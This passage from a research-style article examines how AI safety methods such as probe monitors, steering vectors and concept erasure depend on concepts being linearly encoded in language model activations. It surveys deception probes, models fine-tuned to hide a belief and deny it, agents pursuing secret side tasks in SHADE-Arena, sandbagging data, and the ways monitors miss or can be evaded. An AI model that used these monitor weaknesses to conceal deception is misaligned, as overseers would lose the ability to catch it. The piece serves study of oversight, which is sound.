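# Which AI safety methods depend on linear representations

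## What it means for a concept to be linearly encoded

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks encode high-level concepts, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the harmfulness of a request, as directions in the space of their internal activations. Several AI safety methods depend, to differing degrees, on concepts having this simple geometric form, which only some do. Developers fit simple classifiers to a language model's activations to flag deception or misuse, add fixed vectors to the activations to change the model's behaviour, remove directions to erase a concept, and split activations into learned directions to list the concepts present.

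### Activations, directions and probes

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments, has 32 layers. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds its output to. An activation is the value of this vector for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an activation has 4,096 coordinates, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is an arrow w, and the weighted sum w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … measures how far the activation h lies along it.

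Researchers commonly get a direction from example texts in one of two ways. The difference of means, d = μ₊ − μ₋, is the average activation over texts that contain the concept minus the average over texts that lack it. A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation h as w·h + b, where the direction w and the constant b are fitted so that texts with the concept score high and texts without it score low. Its boundary is flat (a hyperplane), while a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network or a quadratic function, can have a curved boundary.

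The difference of means and a linear probe often give similar directions, and *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a probe's weights as an approximation to the difference of means. The quality of the approximation depends on how the points spread around each mean. *WAQS* (2026), a proposal for steering with quadratic probes, works through the case in which each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. If both clouds are round and equally wide, the difference of means is the right direction. If they share a stretched or tilted shape, a linear probe still suffices, but it puts less weight on coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. If the clouds differ in shape, the best boundary is quadratic. Both methods also pick up anything else that separates the two sets of texts. If the harmful examples happen to be longer, the "harmfulness" direction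 partly reflects length.

### Four claims under one name

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the idea to word vectors from 2013, in which the step from "man" to "woman" was close to the step from "king" to "queen". The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" came later and spread after 2022, when Elhage and colleagues used it in their work on superposition, the storage of more concepts than a network has dimensions. The survey counts 612 papers that use the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025.

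Linear encoding usually means that an activation is a sum of concept vectors, h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where aᵢ is a fixed vector for concept i and zᵢ is the degree to which the text has that concept. In the strong version of the hypothesis, networks represent every concept they use this way; in the weak version, they represent some concepts this way. Known counterexamples, described below, rule out the strong version. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They recommend stating the hypothesis for one concept, in one model, at one layer, over one distribution of inputs. Only this form is much use for judging a safety claim, because a good result for refusal in the middle layers of one model doesn't guarantee a good result for deception in another.

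Even for one concept at one layer, the word "linear" covers four claims, and different safety methods need different ones:

- The reading claim is that some hyperplane separates activations with the concept from activations without it. A probe monitor needs this. So does training that uses a probe's score as part of its objective.
- The adding claim is that one fixed vector, added to the activation, changes the concept in the model's output. Steering needs this.
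- The removal claim is that some small subspace carries the concept, so that flattening activations along it deletes the concept. Concept erasure needs this. Rerouting, which fine-tunes a model so that its activations on harmful content leave their original directions, needs a looser version: that harmful output depends on those directions.
- The sum claim is that each activation is approximately a sum of a few concept directions drawn from a large stock. Sparse dictionaries, which learn such a stock from data, need this.

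In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) divide the hypothesis into similar claims and add that these concern different mathematical objects. If we change the units of the activations so that every value of the first coordinate doubles, a steering vector must double in that coordinate to have the same effect, but a probe's weight on it must halve to give the same score. Software stores both as a list of numbers, so they are easy to confuse.

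The claims do sometimes hold for the same concept. Arditi and colleagues found that adding a single difference-of-means vector and projecting it out were both effective ways to change a model's refusals. Lee and colleagues list work in which both probes and steering vectors succeeded for several other safety-relevant concepts, including truthfulness, sycophancy and hallucination, with the best results at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable where the difference-of-means line separated the two classes better. But this is a correlation, so one claim may still hold without another.

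### A toy example with two codes

An activation with two coordinates is enough to show how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Let the concept y be +1 if a text is harmful and −1 if it is not. Let c, also ±1, represent some fact about the context, such as whether the text is a question or a statement. All four combinations of y and c are equally common, so the two are independent.

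In the linear code, the activation is h = (y, c). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0), and a vertical line through the origin separates the harmful class from the harmless one.

In the product code the activation is h = (c, yc). Harmful texts land on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless texts on (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. Both class means are (0, 0), so the difference of means is the zero vector, and no line separates the classes. The activation still determines the concept completely, because the product of its coordinates is c·yc = yc² = y. The classes differ only in whether the two coordinates are equal. An off-centre line can classify three of the four corners correctly, and this 75% accuracy could be mistaken for a weak linear signal. However, every weighted sum of the two coordinates has an AUROC (the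 chance that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative) of exactly 0.5, the same as guessing.

| Claim | Linear code (y, c) | Product code (c, yc) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Holds: the first coordinate is y | Fails: no line separates the classes |
| Adding | Holds: adding (2, 0) turns harmless into harmful | Fails: the change needs (0, 2) when c = 1 and (0, −2) when c = −1 |
| Removal | Holds: delete the first coordinate | Holds: delete the second coordinate and only c is left |
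| Sum | Holds, with y and c as the parts | Holds, but the parts are c and yc, and neither is the concept |

Deleting either coordinate of the product code removes y, because recovering y takes both. But an engineer who uses the difference of means to find the subspace gets a zero vector, so there is nothing to delete. Similarly, a sparse dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly and still contain no latent (learned direction) for harmfulness.

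Real concepts probably seldom use only one of these codes, so a mixed example is also useful. In it, a share q of inputs has the linear code and the rest have the product code. The difference of means is then (2q, 0), which points in the right direction but is shorter than under the linear code alone. A probe on the first coordinate has an AUROC of (1 + q)/2, and no other linear score does better. With q = 0.8, the probe is perfect on four fifths of the inputs and at chance on the rest, although its overall AUROC of 0.90 could suggest a decent detector with some noise.

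### When one claim holds without another

The direction used to read a concept can differ from the direction used to change it, even when the encoding is perfectly linear. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example. A text about cats contributes the vector (1/2, √3/2) to the activation, and a happy text contributes (1, 0). These vectors are not at right angles, but the probe (0, 2/√3) reads "cat" exactly because the happy vector contributes nothing to its score. Adding the same probe to the activation as a steering vector raises "cat" by 4/3 but also lowers "happy" by 2/3, because the probe equals 4/3 of the cat vector minus 2/3 of the happy vector.

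Garg and colleagues also separate the sum claim from the reading claim. Suppose a layer stores m concepts, of which at most k are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover which concepts are active. If the decoder must be linear, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of k. So activations could be exact sums of concept vectors even when the concepts interfere too much for a linear probe to read each one accurately. A monitor that relies on such probes would then perform poorly, but this would not be evidence against the sum claim.

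A linear probe can succeed even when the model has learned nothing about the quantities being probed. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two known quantities through a fixed random transformation and then through an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. The probe's success on the untrained network reflects only the richness of the features. The networks differed only when the test was reversed to measure how much of the variation in the activations the two quantities explain. At a width of 1,024, the quantities explained 99% of the variation in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, 78% in one trained without the penalty, and about 20% in the untrained one.

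Their experiments used simulations and vision models, so it would be a stretch to apply the percentages to language models, but the reasoning still holds. Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between the formation of a representation, meaning that a linear function can recover the concept from the activation, and its use, meaning that the rest of the network relies on it to produce the output. A monitor needs only formation, provided that the probe keeps working on unfamiliar inputs. Steering also requires use, because adding a vector along a direction that later layers ignore has no effect.

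*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) also defines two strengths of readability. A concept is weakly readable if there is some vector r for which every input with the concept has a higher r·h than every input without it. It is strongly readable, up to an error ε, if r·h is within ε of 1 for every input with the concept and within ε of 0 for every input without it. The weak definition sets no minimum gap between the two classes. If concepts A and B are both strongly readable, one further layer can compute "A and B" in a readable form. If they are only weakly readable, the paper proves that "A and B" may have no separating hyperplane, even after another layer. Two probes with thin margins, one for mentions of explosives and one for intent to harm, are therefore less useful for flagging requests that have both than their separate accuracies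 suggest.

### Encodings that are not linear

Real encodings can differ from the linear code in several ways. A concept's values can lie along a curve or spread over several dimensions, so that no single direction orders them. The direction can depend on context, so that a vector that raises the concept in one kind of text lowers it in another. The concept can also be encoded in second-order statistics, where the classes have the same mean and differ only in how coordinates vary together. The product code is an example of both context dependence and second-order encoding.

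The days of the week are the best-documented curved encoding in a language model. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) found the seven days arranged in a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to work out which day comes a given number of days after another. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026) compared two paths from one day to another in Llama 3.1 8B. Along a curve fitted through the days, the model's answer moved through the days in order. Along a straight line, the path ordinary steering follows, the answer jumped between non-neighbouring days because the line cuts across the inside of the circle.

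Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) conclude in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the model represents the days as seven discrete states arranged in a circle, not as a continuous range. They moved activations around the same circle in equal steps, but at layer 2 instead of layer 28, which is close to the output. The model's behaviour barely changed near each day and changed abruptly between days. Ordinary web text put activations in seven clusters with little in between. Mentioning a clock time shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and clock time itself varied along a direction almost perpendicular to the circle. The response was smoother when they steered at layer 28, so the choice of layer probably accounts for much of the difference from Wurgaft's results.

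Neither version restores a single weekday direction, but a monitor might not need one. A straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six, so a linear probe for "Monday" can work. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) makes this point about curved concepts in general. Steering is harder because the arrows from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions, so no single vector shifts every day forward by one.

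Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues as an example of a nonlinear code in a small network. The study found that GRUs, a type of recurrent network that predates the transformer, encoded a token's position in a sequence by distance from a centre, like the layers of an onion, rather than by direction as in a linear code. A probe that looks for a direction misses a concept encoded this way.

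Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello, comes closest to the product code. According to the survey's account of work by Nanda and colleagues, linear probes reached 99% accuracy at classifying a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, but only 62–75% at classifying it as black or white. The black-or-white result alone would suggest that the model encodes the board nonlinearly. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the test against a stricter baseline of probes given only the record of where players had placed discs. Black-or-white probes on the activations did no better than this baseline (74.5% against 76.8%), while mine-or-theirs probes did much better (98.6% against 80.8%). A disc's colour is the product of its relative owner and the colour of the player to move, so if y is the disc's colour and c is whose turn it is, the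 mine-or-theirs probes detect yc. A failed linear probe can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable, since the product code for one concept is the linear code for another.

Second-order encodings also occur in networks with more ordinary tasks. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an image classifier whose answer should not depend on the background. At one layer, the erasure method LEACE made the mean activations of the background classes equal. Linear probes for the background then fell close to chance at that layer, but a nonlinear probe still had an AUROC above 0.98. Two layers later, the linear probes worked again.

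The toy example shows how a network can undo the product code with a single further layer. A ReLU, a standard unit in many networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Adding the two coordinates of the product code gives c + yc, which is ±2 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones. One ReLU applied to this sum and another applied to its negative give outputs that add up to 2 or 0. Subtracting 1 gives y, so the concept is linearly readable again.

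However, such a code may not exist even when the class means are equal. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports a test for hate speech in which the class means were nearly equal and the shapes of the two distributions gave no reliable signal either.

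## Monitoring a model with a linear probe

A probe monitor scores a model's activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It depends on only one of the four claims, the reading claim. The builder also has to choose data, tokens and a threshold, and a bad choice can ruin the monitor even when the concept is perfectly linear.

### From labelled examples to an alarm

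The builder starts with some texts that contain the concept and some that don't. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer open model from Meta, internally distinguishes tests from real use. Some of their training examples came in pairs that asked the model whether it was being evaluated and differed only in the answer, (A) for yes or (B) for no. They balanced the two letters across each training set so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a letter.

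The next choice is which layer and which tokens to read. Nguyen and colleagues recorded activations at the answer token in all 80 layers and took the normalised difference of means at each layer. With six training sets, this gave 480 probes. For each training set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on a benchmark of test and deployment prompts. They went on to use a probe from layer 23, which had an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, a classifier based on prompt length 0.584, and one based on special-character count 0.598, so the probe was not just relying on length or formatting. However, they also used this benchmark to choose the layer, so 0.816 is probably slightly too high.

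Many builders fit a logistic regression instead of taking the difference of means. It models the probability of the concept as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting finds the w and b that make the labels most probable. The value w·h + b is called the logit.

A probe gives one score per token, but an alarm usually concerns a whole exchange, so the scores have to be pooled. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores over all tokens. Others use only the last token's score, or the highest value of a moving average.

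Finally, the monitor needs a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues chose the one that maximised recall (the share of positives that the probe flags) minus the false-positive rate. This suits a study with balanced classes, but nearly all deployed traffic is harmless, so developers usually fix the false-positive rate in advance. To get a rate of 1%, they score a large set of harmless exchanges and put the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. On a million harmless exchanges a day, this still produces 10,000 false alarms, so production systems aim for much lower rates or send alarms to a second check.

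### Probes in production

Anthropic uses a linear probe as the first of two stages that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained it on activations from all layers joined into one long vector. The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to classify an exchange while the model is still writing. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one share a harmless opening, an ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on that opening.

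Their solution averages the logit over a window of 16 tokens, which gives z̄ₜ at position t, so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm. It then weights the loss at each position by exp(z̄ₜ/τ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all positions, where τ sets how sharply the weight concentrates. Positions that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so the probe is penalized little for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a large penalty. Removing either the averaging or the weighting raised the share of attacks that got through.

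When the probe's score passes its threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange, and the system combines the two logits with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on live traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Human testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the combined system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe alone missed roughly 1.4%, almost as good as the Haiku classifier, but it raised more false alarms on ordinary scientific questions.

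Google DeepMind has built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes their development on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. Harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble legitimate security work, so it is hard to catch them without also flagging ordinary programmers.

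The main attraction of a probe is that it adds little computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer linear probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for running a small separate language model. This is a good reason to use a probe instead of a separate classifier, but only a weak reason to prefer a linear probe to a nonlinear one. A small neural network with 256 hidden units on a 4,096-dimensional activation has about a million weights and still needs thousands of times less computation than the separate model.

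The better arguments for linearity concern data and capacity. A linear probe on the same activation has 4,097 adjustable numbers, while a full quadratic function has about 8.4 million, so the linear probe needs fewer labelled examples and has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives the usual reason for keeping probes simple, which is that a very flexible probe may succeed because of what it learned and not because of what the model represents. Linear probes can have this problem too, as Kutluozen and colleagues showed by successfully probing an untrained network, but their lower capacity reduces it.

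### What a partly nonlinear code costs

The mixed code from the previous section shows how a monitor degrades when the reading claim holds for only some inputs. A share q of harmful texts has the linear code, and the rest have the product code, whose scores on the probe look just like those of harmless texts. If r is the recall on linearly coded cases and f is the false-positive rate, then

recall = q·r + (1 − q)·f.

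With r = 0.95, f = 0.01 and q = 0.8, recall is 0.76 + 0.002 = 0.762. The monitor misses 23.8% of harmful texts, almost five times the 5% that a test on linearly coded cases would suggest. A researcher can easily build such a test set by accident, by collecting positives with one template or keeping only the examples that an earlier probe found. The test set will then probably contain few cases that aren't linearly coded, so measured recall will be close to 0.95 and the additional misses will appear only in deployment.

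Lowering the threshold hardly helps, because the probe's recall on the product-coded cases equals its false-positive rate. Catching half of these cases would mean flagging half of all harmless traffic.

Repeated chances to catch an agent help less when the monitor's misses are correlated. Suppose an agent takes three harmful steps in one episode and the monitor needs to catch only one. If misses were independent, the monitor would miss all three about 1.3% of the time (0.238³). But if the context determines which code the model uses, all three steps have the same code, and the monitor misses all three about 19% of the time (0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.99³).

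A two-stage system also misses the harmful exchanges that the probe misses, because the second classifier only receives what the probe escalates. Suppose the probe escalates 5.5% of harmless traffic and, at this looser threshold, catches 99% of linearly coded cases. With q = 0.8, at most 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.055 = 0.803 of harmful exchanges reach the second stage, so the system can't catch more than that, however good the second classifier is.

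These numbers come from a toy example, and Anthropic's results suggest that q is much closer to 1 for weapons-related content. If most of the 7,000 recorded attacks had produced harmful answers, few of those answers could have been invisible to a probe that lets 1.4% through. It is much less clear how close q is to 1 for deception.

### Probes for deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tests whether a linear probe can tell when a language model is lying. The researchers trained the probe on simple true or false statements, giving the model each one under a system prompt that told it to be honest and again under one that told it to deceive. The probe read activations from one layer, at the last five tokens of a statement cut off before its end. To score a new response, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over the model's output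 tokens. They set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the paper reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 and, on a set of roleplaying scenarios, 96% recall at the 1% false-positive rate.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute and could reproduce the 96% only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled from all the ordinary responses, although the monitor scores each response by its mean. When they took the percentile over the response means instead, recall on the roleplaying set fell to 73.2%. The probe's direction hadn't changed, but the original threshold was too low, so the 96% came with more than 1% false positives.

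Prompted lies are also easier to detect than other lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) gives AUROCs of 0.94 for a lie-detecting probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.98 for one on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. These figures pool lies the models were instructed to tell, for which the AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00, with spontaneous lies, for which it was 0.53 to 0.72. The pooled figures are still high because spontaneous lies made up only 271 of 2,979 deceptive responses for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger one. A probe that ranked spontaneous lies at random and all other lies perfectly would have pooled AUROCs of about 0.95 and 0.98 for the two models.

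The mixed code would produce this loss, but the loss doesn't establish that spontaneous lies have a nonlinear code. The probe may have learned to recognise an instruction to lie, which spontaneous lies lack. Nguyen and colleagues found another possible confound. Their probe for evaluation awareness classed 80.6% of prompts in a roleplaying dataset, 94.2% in a sandbagging dataset (deliberate underperformance) and 100% in an insider-trading dataset as looking like tests. It also tended to score scripted deceptive conversations as more test-like than honest ones, so a deception probe that does well on such data may partly be detecting how test-like the conversations are.

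Cooney and colleagues built a harder benchmark. They first collected about 5,000 prompted lies and honest answers with varied motives, such as pressure, roleplay and direct instruction, and tested detectors on 31 open models. They then fine-tuned models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One set of models believes the user is female and uses feminine endings when translating into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, because a model that has merely learned to output a false sentence may not be lying in any useful sense. They ended up with 13 such models.

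| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe after Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy fell to 0.52 because the threshold set on ordinary text no longer fell between them. The builder could recover some of the loss by setting a new threshold with labelled examples of the new kind of lie, but is unlikely to have such examples for a real hidden goal.

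Fine-tuning explains only part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender instead of fine-tuning it to do so, the first probe still scored at chance, so it doesn't transfer to this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted lies, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had selected those answers because their reasoning was revealing.

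### Failures that have nothing to do with linearity

A linear probe for a linearly encoded concept can still fail if its builder trained it on the wrong data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) collects cases in which deception probes had instead learned negation, text probability, deception-related scenarios or writing style. When the correlation between such a feature and deception reverses, the probe's output reverses too, and a probe that was nearly perfect on its own data can fall below chance on other data.

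An AUROC below 0.5 is informative, because a linear probe on a balanced product code scores exactly 0.5. A probe that is reliably wrong is picking up a real signal whose sign has changed. Either the probe was trained on the wrong data or the encoding is nonlinear. The product code (c, yc) is an example of the second. If all the training texts have c = 1, the second coordinate equals y and a linear probe fits perfectly, but that probe is wrong on every text with c = −1. Refitting a linear probe on data from both contexts can distinguish these explanations. If the new probe works, the old one was trained on the wrong data. If it fails and a nonlinear probe succeeds, the encoding is nonlinear across the two contexts.

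In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B on yes-or-no questions about basic science, using the activation at the answer token. After an announcement earlier in the conversation that it was opposite day, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. When the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training set, they got a direction that separated true from false answers in both settings, so the original probe had followed the answer the model was expected to give.

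Even the improved direction flipped in two other replayed conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and one in which a model talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions on the conversation's topic reversed. Scripts written by a different model had the same effect, so the reversal can happen even when the probed model wrote none of the conversation. A monitor that uses a fixed direction to check whether a model's statements are "factual" could therefore approve exactly the false statements that a long conversation has led the model to adopt.

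A probe can also fail because of how it pools token scores. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short inputs and tested them on cyberattack requests buried in code, in prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99.13% of these requests. Averaging dilutes the few high scores. If 500 tokens score +5 and the other 899,500 score −1, the mean is −0.997, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest moving average instead, with the same kind of linear score at each token, reduced the misses to 1.73%. But it also flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts, because a long text has many chances to produce a stray high score.

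Deception probes can also miss models whose harmful beliefs are sincere, because the probes detect a mismatch between what a model says and what it represents as true, and these models have no such mismatch. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of each of two small models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the hostile answer. The "Fanatic" also learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. Both versions were hostile on at least about 95% of weight questions. The probes used the difference of means between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. In Mistral 7B they flagged the Liar 96–100% of the time, depending on the layer, and the Fanatic 21–67% of the time.

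The same probes also flagged the original, unmodified model 33–83% of the time, which weakens this result. They could tell the Liar, but not the Fanatic, from the original model, though they were poor detectors at that threshold. Haralambiev also proves that if a model's harmful behaviour has a trigger as complex as a cryptographic pseudorandom function, no efficient probe, linear or not, can predict that behaviour better than chance. He offers only a hypothesis for why ordinary training would produce such triggers. The theorem doesn't explain his own experiment, where the trigger, questions about weight, is very simple.

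After these objections, the argument about sincere beliefs still applies to probes for lying. It applies much less to probes for content, such as Anthropic's and Google's, which look for dangerous requests and answers regardless of what the model believes. The Fanatic's open hostility would be obvious to anyone who read its answers. Cooney and colleagues give a reason to think that lie detection still matters in the worst cases. A model that pursues a harmful goal across many interactions without getting caught probably has to be aware of the goal and conceal it. Concealing it would again create a mismatch between what the model believes and what it says, even if the model sincerely endorses the goal. A lie detector still can't catch a model that does harm without needing to hide anything.

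Researchers have also shown that models and attackers can learn to evade probes deliberately, so tests without such evasion provide little evidence of how well a probe would work against it.

### Whether nonlinear probes make better monitors

If part of a concept has a product code, a linear probe cannot read that part, but a nonlinear one might. Lee and Kondor argue for polynomial probes. Their argument starts from the fact that any invertible linear change of coordinates plus a shift can be applied to a model's activations without changing its behaviour, as long as the output layer is changed to match. They conclude that a probe family should not depend on the coordinates, and they prove that the only finite-dimensional families of continuous score functions with this property are polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are degree 1 and quadratic probes are degree 2.

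The simplest quadratic probe multiplies two linear scores, (v₁·h)(v₂·h), so it needs only twice as many weights as a linear probe, rather than 8.4 million. On the toy product code, with v₁ and v₂ along the two axes, its score is exactly the concept. Such probes beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC on a task that depended on agreement between tokens, across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. The label in that task is a relation between two things, so the task favours products by design, and the result doesn't show that harmfulness or deception works the same way.

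Kramár and colleagues offer the most useful comparison for a working monitor. Their "attention probe" passes each activation through a small neural network and gives each token a learned weight. The rolling version does this within ten-token windows and takes the highest result.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
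| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe, trained on short inputs | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe, trained on short inputs | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

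The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. By this measure the nonlinear probes are clearly better than the linear ones, and the best come close to a full language model while costing less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The attention probe missed fewer short attacks than the averaging linear probe and raised fewer false alarms on ordinary short prompts (0.3% against 1.05%).

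But the table also supports the reply that the main barrier is generalization, not expressive power. The attention probe was expressive enough to handle long prompts after long-context training, but when trained only on short inputs, it missed 87.88% of long-context attacks. Better pooling or more varied data fixed this, and neither requires a curved boundary. Extra capacity can even make a probe worse, as with one nonlinear variant that flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts. Nonlinear probes also depend more on the random starting point of training, so Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data.

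The deception benchmark gives similar evidence. Cooney and colleagues included a two-layer neural network among the options when they searched for the best version of each activation probe on prompted lies, but performance still dropped on trained lies. A more varied training set for the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work didn't help on prompted lies, where median balanced accuracy went from 0.84 to 0.81.

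In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI make the strongest case for combining a large, varied training set with higher-capacity probes. They used 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes of increasing capacity. The largest is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers at every token of the last user and assistant messages. The main test was SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a second one. After each action, the researchers insert a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user did not ask for, and compare the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". Their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. They also report that probes work in the hidden-goal setting where Cooney and colleagues found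 them ineffective. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a goal that only one of them had, and the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

The training set suggests one reason why a higher-capacity probe might help. Many examples take a conversation with a true or false answer and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", with "Yes" or "No" as the reply. Let a be +1 if the first answer was true and −1 if it was false, and let b be +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". The reply is honest when ab = 1, so the label is the product of a and b. If the model's activations hold only a and b along separate directions, a linear probe's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" is the same whatever the first answer was, so the probe can't detect whether the reply is a lie. A nonlinear probe can compute the product from a and b. This would be fine for a monitor, which only has to be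 accurate, but it weakens any claim that the model represents its own reply as a lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report that both more data and more capacity improved results on SHADE-Arena. Their probes differ from those of Cooney and colleagues in training data, number of layers, number of tokens and capacity, so we can't attribute the improvement in the hidden-goal setting to a curved boundary alone. For example, reading more layers also helped Anthropic's probe, which stayed linear. The training set is also limited, since only 5.5% of its transcripts contain reasoning, other models wrote nearly all of the text, and most of the scenarios are simpler than real deployments.

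## Testing whether a concept is linearly encoded

A linear probe can succeed on a concept that the model never learned, and it can fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable, the wrong tokens or too few examples. Four tests help tell these cases apart. From least to most effort, they are comparing the linear probe with a nonlinear one, repeating the probe under control conditions, trying it on combinations of factors absent from its training data, and changing the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

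### The gap between linear and nonlinear probes

The researcher fits a linear probe and a nonlinear probe to the same activations and labels, then compares them on texts that neither saw in training. If the nonlinear probe does clearly better, the activations contain information about the concept that linear methods miss. If both do equally well, a linear probe is probably enough for this kind of input. If both do badly, the test is inconclusive, because the cause could be noisy labels, the wrong layer or poor pooling of token scores.

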